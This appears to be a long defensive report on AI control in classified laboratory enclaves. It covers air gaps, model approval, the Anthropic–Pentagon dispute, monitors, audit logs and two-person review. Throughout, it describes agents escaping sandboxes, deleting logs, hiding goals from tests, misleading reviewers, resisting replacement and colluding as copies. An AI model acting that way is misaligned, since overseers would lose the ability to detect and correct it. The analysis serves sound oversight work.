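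An air gap also prevents the developer from monitoring the agents. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but alerts from behind an air gap never reach them. Contracts can give a developer's cleared staff a role inside a classified deployment, but a few visiting advisers cannot replace a team on call day and night. The laboratory's own staff therefore have to recognise misaligned behaviour, and they will see less of it than a developer that can compare millions of conversations.

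Secrecy is a poor reason to accept these drawbacks in full. An inbound data diode could deliver patches, new monitors and warnings about faulty models every day without creating a route out. Sending reports out is harder, but an enclave could use a form with a few fixed fields, such as the model's version and the type of failure, to tell a developer that something went wrong without describing its work.

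### Whether established controls are enough

Many security professionals find the alarm over rogue agents overdone. In Johnson's article on the "hacking apocalypse", several of them, including Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, take the summer's incidents seriously but think familiar methods can largely handle such agents. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists methods such as monitoring agents' activity, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, but concedes that these controls sacrifice some capability and speed. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the internet, because it included no explanation of how the agents would persist or evade the police.

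The summer's incidents mostly support them. Leaving a test environment connected by mistake is an old kind of error, and so is leaving credentials exposed. OpenAI had monitors but had not switched them on for these tests. The federal agencies' October 2026 guidance recommends many of the same familiar controls. An air gap is itself an established control, and the evidence so far suggests it works very well against an agent that tries to reach the outside.

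OpenAI's sandbox fits the experts' view less well. The company had tested it, but the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the two newest models still defeated it every time. The experts could fairly reply that the network had no security team, which is one of the controls they consider essential. It would be more useful to find out whether such a team could notice and stop a model that needs 15 hours to complete the attack, or 5 in its fastest run.

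Their argument also concerns a different danger, since they dispute that AI agents could seize the internet or wipe out humanity. A laboratory has to worry about an agent with a valid login that corrupts a routine it was told to maintain. Firewalls, patches and network divisions keep intruders away from that routine, but the agent is allowed to edit it. Permissions can reduce the number of files at risk, and monitoring may catch a suspicious edit if the monitor understands the physics. The laboratory therefore needs people or programs that can tell whether the agent's work is correct, which security offices have seldom had to provide.

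An enclave would do well to keep its air gap but plan for agents as though it had none. Each agent would get its own sandbox, and the agents' cluster would have as few links as possible to the rest of the enclave. Before any agent-written code leaves the enclave, someone would check what the code does as well as what information it reveals.

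## Approving models for an enclave and restricting the untrusted ones

The officials who admit a model to an enclave rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as who made it, how it was delivered and what kind of system it will run on. Nobody can learn what a model does by reading its weights, the way a reviewer can with a numerical library's source code.

### From supplier to running model

The best public description of the process comes from a 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the department's decision to exclude the company's Claude models. Much of the account of how Claude had reached government networks is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. The technical details come largely from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. He is not neutral, but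 the government did not rebut him on these points and relied on his description of the testing.

Officials first vet the company that makes the model. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a contractor support classified work. These investigations cover who owns and runs a firm, whether foreigners influence it and whether it can protect secrets, but not how its products behave.

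Officials can also exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Two federal statutes define this term, and both definitions involve somebody tampering with a product. The narrower one covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The broader one, from 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. A model that acquired a goal by accident fits neither definition well, because nobody put the goal there.

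The next check is on the system that will host the model. Assessors review its access rules, encryption, logging and other security controls, and a senior official then signs an authorisation to operate, which is a written acceptance of the remaining risk. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work. Most of the controls reviewed for such an authorisation would be the same for any other software hosted in the cloud.

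The Pentagon and the companies that host Claude evaluate each new version before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

This is the only step that examines what the model does, and it seems to measure competence more than propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A model that summarises intelligence reports as well as an analyst will do well, but prompts about ordinary work are unlikely to reveal whether it would also alter a file to avoid being replaced. The section on insider threats described tests for such behaviour, but nothing in the ruling suggests that approval depends on them.

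When a developer sends model weights to an enclave, the usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer calculates the hash before sending the file, and the enclave calculates it again when the file arrives. If the two match, nobody altered the file on the way, but the check can't detect problems that arose in training.

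A model's weights do not change after it is installed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Claude could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that deployed models are static. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model, so it has to train a new one that replaces the old one completely and goes through the tests again.

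An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because it also depends on the agent's instructions, its tools, the documents it reads and the notes it keeps. Staff can change all of these in an afternoon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, published in March 2026, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described the department's use of Claude as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Suppose a laboratory approves a model for that kind of use, and a year later a research group connects it to a job scheduler. For AI control this is almost a new system, though a busy official might treat it as a minor configuration change because the supplier, weights and hash are the same. New permissions should therefore trigger reauthorisation, just as a new version does.

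### Approved models and trusted models

Security officers and AI control researchers mean different things by "trusted model". Security officers judge a model by where it came from and who is answerable for it, while control researchers judge it by whether it could be undermining its overseers, so a model can meet either standard without meeting the other.

| | Trusted in the control sense | Untrusted in the control sense |
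|---|---|---|
| **Approved for the enclave** | A small, older model that staff have tested for years and use to flag odd log entries | OpenAI's o3 on Venado |
| **Not approved** | A small, thoroughly studied university model that nobody has submitted for authorisation | The Claude agent that reportedly ran inside a Pentagon network on a contractor's login |

Approved but untrusted models are the difficult case. A cleared supplier, a signed authorisation and good test scores each give staff a reason to be less careful, but none of them shows that the model is free of hidden goals. A small university model might make a good monitor but lack approval, because no company stands to earn enough from it to pay for the paperwork.

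The Pentagon's position in court was close to the control researchers' view. In his memorandum, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned of a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer, the government's lawyers were instead arguing that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update.

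That argument works only if the department's own tests could miss a goal that somebody planted in Claude. The lawyers may well be right that the tests could miss it, although Judge Lin noted that the department had never explained why its testing would be insufficient. But the lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Tests that are too weak to catch a planted goal are also too weak to catch one that arose by accident in a model from OpenAI or Google.

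### Narrower tasks and a second check

Since approval cannot make a model trusted, an enclave has to limit what the model does. AI control generally uses an untrusted model where its ability matters most and its mistakes can be repaired, and leaves the most sensitive work to a trusted model or a person. A trusted model or a person also checks the untrusted model's work, ideally before it takes effect.

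On the hypothetical cluster, the 40 agents could read code, compare results and start test runs fairly freely, as long as the runs wrote only to temporary storage. Edits to shared routines would need a check. If 2,000 of the 200,000 daily actions were such edits and each took ten minutes to review, people would need about 333 hours a day, or 42 full-time reviewers. If a trusted model read all the edits and passed the most doubtful tenth to people, the human work would fall to about 33 hours a day, or a little over four reviewers.

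Agents should not maintain the monitor, manage the logs or install the next model, just as they should have no say over access rights. Most of these jobs are routine enough for an ordinary script, a weak model or an administrator, so enclaves lose little by excluding agents from them.

The hardest tasks to assign are those that need the best model and could also do the most harm, such as repairing a subtle fault in a physics routine that dozens of programs use. A weaker model may repair it badly, and a person may take a week. A laboratory could let the untrusted agent find and explain the fault, and have someone else write the correction. The agent could still mislead that person with a false explanation, but a physicist can check the explanation against the equations, and the agent cannot modify the routine.

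### Choosing a monitor

The easiest monitor to obtain is often a model already in the enclave. When a laboratory installs a new model, it can keep the old one to check the new one's work, since the old model is already authorised and staff know how it behaves. Operators spend months learning which of a model's outputs need a second look, as Scientific American pointed out when the Pentagon began to remove Claude. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one made different ones. If a laboratory keeps the old model as a monitor, it can still use some of what its staff have learned.

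An old model is weaker, which makes it easier to trust but also more likely to miss problems. Checking is often easier than doing, so a monitor can detect that an agent has edited a file outside its task even if the monitor could never have written that file. It will do worse at detecting errors in the physics. If an agent changes the fourth digit of a constant, a monitor that cannot interpret the routine has no basis for flagging the change.

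This capability gap also grows by default. If a laboratory replaces its agents every six months and its monitor every two years, the agents will be three generations ahead by the time a new monitor arrives. The laboratory can reduce the problem by requiring small edits, each with a plain statement of purpose and a test the monitor can run. It can also reject any edit the monitor cannot follow, though agents will get less done under these rules.

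A better reform would be to approve an agent and its monitor as a pair. If officials authorise each model separately, a laboratory can upgrade its agents, pass every check and not realise that its monitor has stopped catching anything. Before each upgrade, staff could have the new agent write deliberately faulty edits, test the monitor on them, and refuse the upgrade if the monitor misses too many.

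An older model from the same supplier may also share the new model's faults, because developers tend to reuse data and methods across generations and often use one model to help train another. The experiment in which a Claude model misgraded transcripts of another Claude model's refusals shows how this could affect monitoring. Another supplier's model is a better choice but not fully independent, since developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on the output of each other's models.

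Until early 2026, Claude was the only model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Any model used to monitor Claude there would therefore also have had to be Claude.

An enclave with no suitable model has to rely on its staff for review. This works well for a small project, because physicists know what the code is for and do not share the model's training. But it limits how many agents the enclave can run. On the hypothetical cluster, each agent makes 50 edits a day to shared routines. A person who spends ten minutes on each edit can review 48 in eight hours, so the laboratory would need about one reviewer per agent.

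### The May 2026 agreements

The Pentagon widened its choice of models on 1 May 2026, when it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection AI to put their systems on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Nik Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, DW, 2026). Oracle joined later the same day. According to Breaking Defense (2026), some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details, so the announcement was not a list of models in service.

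The department said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock". Michael had said on a podcast in March that he wanted all the suppliers on the same terms "because I need redundancy", meaning that if one model failed or refused a task, another could take over. The same contracts could also support AI control, with one supplier's model as the agent and another's as its monitor. But the eight agreements probably provide fewer than eight independent families of models, because several of the companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing and also host models built by others.

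Approval has apparently become much faster as well. People in the industry said that getting an AI system onto classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now takes less than three, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The Pentagon did not supply these figures, and they do not show which steps became shorter. (The 18 months that Anthropic spent on its facility clearance were for vetting the company, not a model.)

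A faster approval process is not obviously worse for AI control. Much of the old delay was probably queues and paperwork, since Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". If the old process hardly examined models' propensities, shortening it would remove little scrutiny of them. A faster process also improves safety by letting a corrected model replace a faulty one in three months instead of 18.

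The most useful tests do not need 18 months either. If each of the 30,000 trials in the earlier vetting example takes 15 minutes, 100 copies of the model working at once would finish them in just over three days. It takes longer to design trials that resemble the enclave's real work, find cleared people to write them and study the odd results. Three months could be enough if the work starts on the first day and the supplier does not change the model partway through.

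Some failures take longer than three months to appear. An agent's small edits might do harm only after accumulating for half a year, and reviewers may take as long to start approving them without reading them. A quick approval should therefore cover only a narrow use at first. A laboratory might give a new model read-only access for three months, then let it make edits that somebody reviews, and extend its permissions as evidence builds up.

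Officials will find it hard to be this patient. GenAI.mil users deployed thousands of autonomous agents in the platform's first five months, according to the department's own count in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. People used to that pace will expect it on classified networks too.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was not part of the May agreements, although it had been the first AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law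 did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Within days NNSA told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models. An enclave can therefore lose a model within days for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. If that model monitors the agents, the laboratory has to stop them or run them unmonitored, so it should have a spare monitor.

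The department's concern grew out of the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. After the raid, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. Ma reports that he wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened" during the next raid. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that government lawyers later wrote that the department "is not required to tolerate the risk" of critical systems failing at such moments.

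This was a reasonable worry about a system the military had come to depend on. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals with the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

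Anthropic answered that once Claude was installed, it had no such control and could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Ramasamy denied that there was any "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The two remaining restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and it said publicly that its models would stay available on its proposed terms for as long as required. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own contractors, but the company objected to the use of a law that it says Congress wrote to stop sabotage by hostile actors.

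The courts have disagreed, partly because the government used both supply-chain statutes. In August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the narrower statute and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it instead, in four pages, while he was negotiating the contract. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

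In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the broader statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It left the president and the secretary to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its own restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

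The majority made the stronger technical argument about updates. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Freezing a model therefore protects an enclave from the model's developer only until the next version arrives.

However, the majority's reading of the statute could work against safety. Developers use much the same methods to make a model refuse a customer's request as to make it behave well in general. A model trained to stop when an instruction would disable its monitor will also stop when a user has a lawful reason for giving that instruction. Under a definition that ignores motive, an official could call this refusal a supply chain risk too. A sensible official would not, but suppliers may still decide that they take the least risk by selling the model that refuses least.

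According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making nuclear weapons. That rule is sensible for the public but an obstacle at Los Alamos, so a weapons laboratory may need a variant without such restrictions. Tests of the public version would then be only indirect evidence about the model the laboratory runs. The variant would also have far fewer users to discover its faults, and most of them would not be free to discuss what they found.

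### The developer's role after delivery

Claude Gov includes a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Because the monitor scores prompts, it is probably better at detecting misuse by people than misalignment in the model. This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, where the company had to show that it could not interfere. But it is bad for AI control, because the people most likely to recognise a misaligned Claude cannot see what it is doing.

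OpenAI promised the weapons laboratories use-case reviews and cleared advisers, so it has kept more of a role there, at least on paper. Its agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, is harder to judge. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public.

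OpenAI and the department had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. The value of such a layer depends on who runs it, whether it can block an action and who sees its alerts. If OpenAI runs a layer that can block actions, it could block a lawful request during an operation, which is what Michael feared from Anthropic. A layer that can only record is closer to the monitor in Claude Gov.

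An enclave can let a developer monitor a model without letting it update the model or switch it off. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute tended to treat these powers as a single kind of access that the developer either has or lacks. Monitoring is the power the developer most needs and the department has least reason to fear. Inside the enclave, the developer's cleared staff could use read-only accounts to view risk scores and samples of an agent's actions.

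Only the developer can train a new version of a model, but the enclave alone should decide when to install it. The enclave should also keep the previous version in case the new one behaves worse.

Only the enclave should be able to switch a model off. A remote switch for the developer would require a connection through the air gap, which attackers would try to use. But the developer will often learn of a serious fault first, from customers elsewhere. A contract could give the developer one day to warn every enclave that runs the model. It could also require each enclave either to suspend the model's sensitive tasks or to record who decided to continue and why.

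## Monitoring, audit and two-person review

A record of who chose to keep a faulty model running is useful only if nobody can alter it and somebody eventually reads it. Secure institutions are fairly good at protecting records. Agents make the records much harder to review because they produce far more text than people do, and secrecy rules limit who may read them.

### What audit rules record and protect

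Most US government computers follow audit rules from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls. Agencies choose controls according to how sensitive a system is, and classified systems use a stricter selection from the same catalogue. The institution decides which events to log, such as logins, failed attempts to open a file, changes to permissions and any use of administrator rights. Each record must show what happened, when and where, the source and outcome, and which people, programs or files were involved.

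Other controls protect the logs themselves. The institution can let only a few administrators manage them, keep copies on a physically separate machine, and require two people to approve any deletion. The catalogue also has an option to shut down all or part of a system if its logging fails. Enclaves should probably use this option for agents, even though few laboratories would stop their scientists' work whenever a log server crashed, because pausing 40 agents for an hour causes little disruption.

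Separation of duties divides a sensitive job among several people so that nobody can both do harm and hide it. NIST's standard example is that the people who grant access rights should not also run the audit logs. Someone who did both could grant themselves access to a compartment, copy its files and erase the log entries that recorded it.

An agent that maintains a cluster can end up with permission to delete logs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that gives an agent broad rights so that it can install patches. An employee outside the IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The employee is the malicious one in this example, but a misaligned agent with the same rights could delete the logs on its own. The Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs,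 and that a person approve any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

### What an agent adds to the log

A conventional audit record might show that at 14:05 agent 17, working for a named physicist, changed a routine. If a person had made the change, an investigator could ask them why. With an agent, the best available explanation is in the text it read and wrote beforehand, so the Directorate recommends logging prompts, internal reasoning, tool calls and memory use as well as the final action.

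The prompt is the text the agent received, including its instructions. It helps an investigator tell misuse from misalignment, because it shows whether somebody asked for the change. Tool calls are the commands the agent sends to other programs, and they are the best evidence of what it did. But some tools run outside the part of the system that the institution monitors, so the log records the call but not what the program did next.

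A reasoning trace is the text that a model produces while it works out what to do. Traces are often the easiest part of a log to understand, but the model writes them just as it writes everything else, so a harmless-looking trace does not prove a harmless purpose. The Directorate suggests flagging cases where an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intention. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Hobbhahn (2026) argues in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are already degrading. An enclave that builds its audits around readable reasoning may have to rebuild them sooner than its usual procurement cycle allows.

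Sub-agents make it harder to establish who did what. If several agents share the job of updating a record and the result is wrong, each agent's log may cover only a fragment of the work. Every log entry should therefore name the agent's parent and the person at the top of the chain. Investigators also need the logs from the original run, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and a second run without errors does not show that the first had none.

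Keeping all this text takes little storage. If each of the hypothetical cluster's 200,000 daily actions comes with 5,000 tokens of context, the logs grow by about 4 gigabytes a day, or 1.5 terabytes a year. A year's logs would be roughly a millionth of what Livermore's computing centre stores. Searching the logs is harder, because they are repetitive and loosely structured.

No detailed federal standard for these logs exists yet, so each enclave has to decide what to record. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, which federal agencies now have to call "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026. NIST plans separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. As of late October, its project page listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft of either set.

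### Who may read the logs

An agent's log contains what the agent read, so the label rules require the log to carry the combined label of that material. If an agent compared results from compartments A and B, only people with access to both can read its log. In an ordinary company, a security team gathers all the logs in one place and searches them together. Anyone who did this in an enclave would see material from every compartment in which an agent had worked. The monitor would then have the widest access in the enclave, possibly wider than the laboratory director's. The combined log would also be the most valuable thing for a spy to steal.

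A monitor with access to one compartment avoids this danger but misses patterns that cross compartments. In the example from the first section, the revision in A looked like maintenance and the shift in B had no visible cause. Repeated edits can go unnoticed for the same reason. If an agent makes one odd edit in each of ten compartments, each compartment's reviewer sees only what looks like a single slip.

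The simplest arrangement is to appoint reviewers in each compartment. It breaks no access rules, and the reviewers know the science. But ten compartments with one reviewer on each of three daily shifts would need 30 reviewers, even if alarms were rare. In a small compartment, the only available reviewer may be a close colleague of the scientist who is waiting for the agent's results.

Alternatively, each compartment's monitor could send a central desk alerts that give only the time, the agent's identity and the type of problem. Timing alone is a poor way to link alerts, though. If the monitors in A and B each raise 100 alerts a day, spread evenly, chance alone will produce about 420 pairs a day in which an alert in B follows one in A within an hour. If alerts also carried a code for the dataset involved, and were spread evenly among 500 shared datasets, fewer than one chance pair a day would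 match on both time and dataset. The desk could then ask someone to look at a match without knowing what either alert was about. Some laboratories will find even this too revealing, because the fact that A sends data to B may itself be secret.

Somebody still has to open both records, which is the argument for a small central team with access to everything. Suppose compartment reviewers handle 2,000 alarms a day and pass on the 40 that seem to involve another compartment. At 15 minutes each, those 40 give the central team ten hours of work a day, enough for two people. If the team had to read all 2,000 alarms, it would need more than 20 people, which is a lot to trust with full access.

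A program can be given wide access to logs more safely than a person can. Operators can start a fresh copy of a monitoring model for each batch of logs, with no memory of earlier batches and no network connection, and let it output only a record number and a score. The model could then compare records but would have almost no way to reveal what it had read. This works less well for harm that builds up over weeks, because a monitor without memory cannot connect a recent edit with one made weeks earlier. The monitor should be a trusted model or a simpler program, not a copy of the agents' own model.

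The best arrangement probably combines reviewers in each compartment, a central desk that sees alerts without their content, and two or three fully cleared people who may open both records when the desk finds a match. It would still miss cross-compartment harm that raised no alarm on one side, as with the tidy revision in A. To catch such harm, the fully cleared reviewers should be able to examine recent changes in A after an alarm in B, even if nobody in A has noticed anything wrong.

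### How many alarms people can handle

How many reviewers these teams need depends mostly on the number of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the cluster's 200,000 daily actions, it raises 2,000 false alarms a day, which take 167 hours to review at five minutes each. A setting that wrongly flags only 0.1% reduces this to 200 false alarms and 17 hours, but it will miss more real harm.

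Suppose the agents commit two harmful acts a day and the monitor catches 90% of them at the 1% setting. The share of alarms that are real is

d·h / (d·h + f·(N − h)),

where d is the detection rate, h the number of harmful acts, f the false-alarm rate and N the number of actions. This comes to 1.8 real alarms among about 2,000, or one in 1,100. The table compares the two settings on the assumption that detection falls to 60% at the stricter one.

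| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 2,000 | 200 |
| Review time a day | 167 hours | 17 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | 21 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Harmful acts missed | 1 every 5 days | 4 every 5 days |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 170 |

The 1% setting's higher detection rate depends on reviewers staying attentive through many false alarms. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm handles 96 a day, and would see a real one about once every 12 working days. People who are nearly always right to dismiss alarms become quicker to dismiss them. If the reviewers dismiss half of the real ones, overall detection drops from 90% to 45%, which is worse than the strict setting with two attentive reviewers.

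Two harmful acts a day is also a pessimistic assumption. If there were two a year, only one alarm in about 400,000 would be real at the 1% setting, and a full-time reviewer would see a real one about every 18 years. Airport screeners hardly ever find a bomb, so some agencies project images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. A laboratory could likewise mix deliberately faulty edits into the alarms. This would keep reviewers alert and show how many faults they miss, which few institutions know.

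A second monitor could also filter the alarms before people see them. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers would get about 200 alarms a day, of which one in 125 would be real. Total detection would be 81%, compared with the 60% assumed for the strict setting, for the same amount of human work. This holds only if the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated.

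### Random audits

Monitors miss harmful actions that look ordinary, so auditors should also examine some actions that raised no alarm. If they check a random 5% of these and recognise every bad act they see, the chance of catching at least one of k bad acts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 5% for one bad act, 40% for 10 and about 95% for 60. Random audits are therefore good at detecting repeated bad acts but nearly useless against a single decisive one, such as the deletion of an archive.

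The auditors also have to recognise the bad acts they examine. If they notice only half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78% when there are 60 bad acts and to 22% when there are 10. Bad physics is hard to notice in the 30 seconds that the first section allowed for reading an action.

Auditors can catch more with the same effort if they sample more selectively. Checking 5% of all actions at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours a day. In that time, auditors could instead spend ten minutes on each of 500 edits to shared routines, a quarter of the 2,000 that agents make. If ten of those 2,000 edits were bad, a careful auditor would catch at least one 94% of the time. The institution would still have to sample other actions lightly, or they would go unexamined. Agents should not be able to find out which actions the auditors will choose.

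### The two-person rule

Checking the most dangerous actions afterwards is too late, so secure institutions often use a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part. The US military applies this rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people must be able to detect when the other does something wrong. Edward Snowden, a systems administrator employed by a contractor, copied a large number of National Security Agency files. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then announced in 2013 that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. NIST's catalogue calls this dual authorisation. It suggests rotating the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion, and advises caution about using it where safety depends on an immediate response.

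The military's condition that each person must be able to detect the other's errors is the important one for agents. A second reviewer who cannot follow the physics adds hardly any protection. If an agent proposes an edit and the scientist who assigned the work approves it, only one person has looked at the edit, and that person wants the work finished. A laboratory should require two reviewers other than the agent and the person who gave it the task.

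How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share q of harmful edits, and their misses have correlation r, then the share that both miss is

q² + r·q(1 − q).

The first term is the rate at which two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. For q = 0.2, two independent reviewers both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 they both miss 20%, the same as one reviewer alone.

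Identical copies of a model add little protection when they review each other's work. A copy can catch some accidental errors, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. But if the model has a hidden goal that favours a harmful edit, every copy has the same reason to approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person for high stakes. If the agents all run on one model, their approvals are a weak safeguard, and the protection for high-stakes actions comes mostly from the person.

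Human reviewers can also make correlated errors. They may have learned the subject from the same professor, or both may have read the agent's summary of the edit instead of the code. The second reviewer may also check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature. Laboratories can reduce this correlation with little effort by having both people read the actual change and record a verdict before either learns the other's.

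A weaker second reviewer who makes different mistakes from the first can be a better choice than a stronger one who makes similar mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of harmful edits, the other misses 40%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 8%, whereas two reviewers who each miss 20% would together miss 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. A mediocre monitor from another supplier, or an engineer from another group, may therefore be a better second reviewer than another expert from the same team.

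Two-person review takes too much staff time to use for routine edits. Having two people spend ten minutes on each of the 2,000 daily edits to shared routines would take 667 staff hours a day, or 83 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only 20 actions a day would take less than seven hours. Those actions might include deleting research data, changing permissions, installing a new model and exporting code. Staff should list in advance the actions that require review, since the Directorate warns against leaving an agent to decide when it needs human approval.

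### How extra reviewers can weaken security

Adding reviewers can also make an institution less secure. Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Each extra guard might be the insider the others are there to stop. Guards may also work less carefully when they know someone else is checking, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

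Insiders pose the greatest risk when they have access to everything. If each reviewer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, a team of two has a 0.2% chance of including a disloyal member, and a team of 83 has an 8% chance. A laboratory should therefore not deal with a backlog by clearing more people for both compartments. Adding reviewers raises the risk of leaks more than the risk of sabotage, because under a two-person rule a disloyal reviewer can leak secrets alone but needs a second person to approve a harmful edit.

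Two reviewers can catch fewer harmful edits than one if both become less careful. In this example, a careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of harmful edits. A pair does worse than that if each member misses more than about 45%, even if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 31%. Testing reviewers with deliberately faulty edits would reveal such a decline, provided the laboratory measures each reviewer separately.

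Sagan's point about risk-taking seems the most likely to apply to agents, because laboratories have strong reasons to give them more work. Suppose agents make 2,000 edits a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a single reviewer misses 20% of the harmful ones. An average of 0.4 harmful edits then get through each day. If the laboratory adds a second reviewer, which cuts the share missed to 12%, its managers may feel safe enough to let the agents make 10,000 edits a day. An average of 1.2 harmful edits would then get through each day, three times as many as before.

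Sagan reasons from organisational theory and past cases, and does not measure how often these effects outweigh the benefits. Two-person review is still sensible for a short list of dangerous actions. His argument is strongest against widening an agent's permissions on the grounds that a second person must sign off.

### Models as monitors

People cannot read 200,000 actions a day, so models will do most of the first reading. METR's president told Congress that AI companies already rely on AI monitors in their test environments for the same reason, as Johnson reported. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) adds that companies often build these monitors from their own internal models. That makes shared faults more likely, contrary to the third assumption of AI control.

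NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It may also apply to organisations that use such agents. Johnson reports that it cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models. The passage Johnson quotes covers only testing the controls before use. It recommends testing them with both people and AI systems, and using AI to attack the controls only where a mistake could not damage critical systems.

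That last condition matters a good deal for a weapons laboratory. The obvious way to test a monitor is to have a capable model try to get past it, but on a classified cluster the model might damage something real. A laboratory would need to run such tests on a separate copy of its monitoring system that contains no secret data. The guidance also includes a practice on validating and securing the monitors themselves, and recommends designing security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

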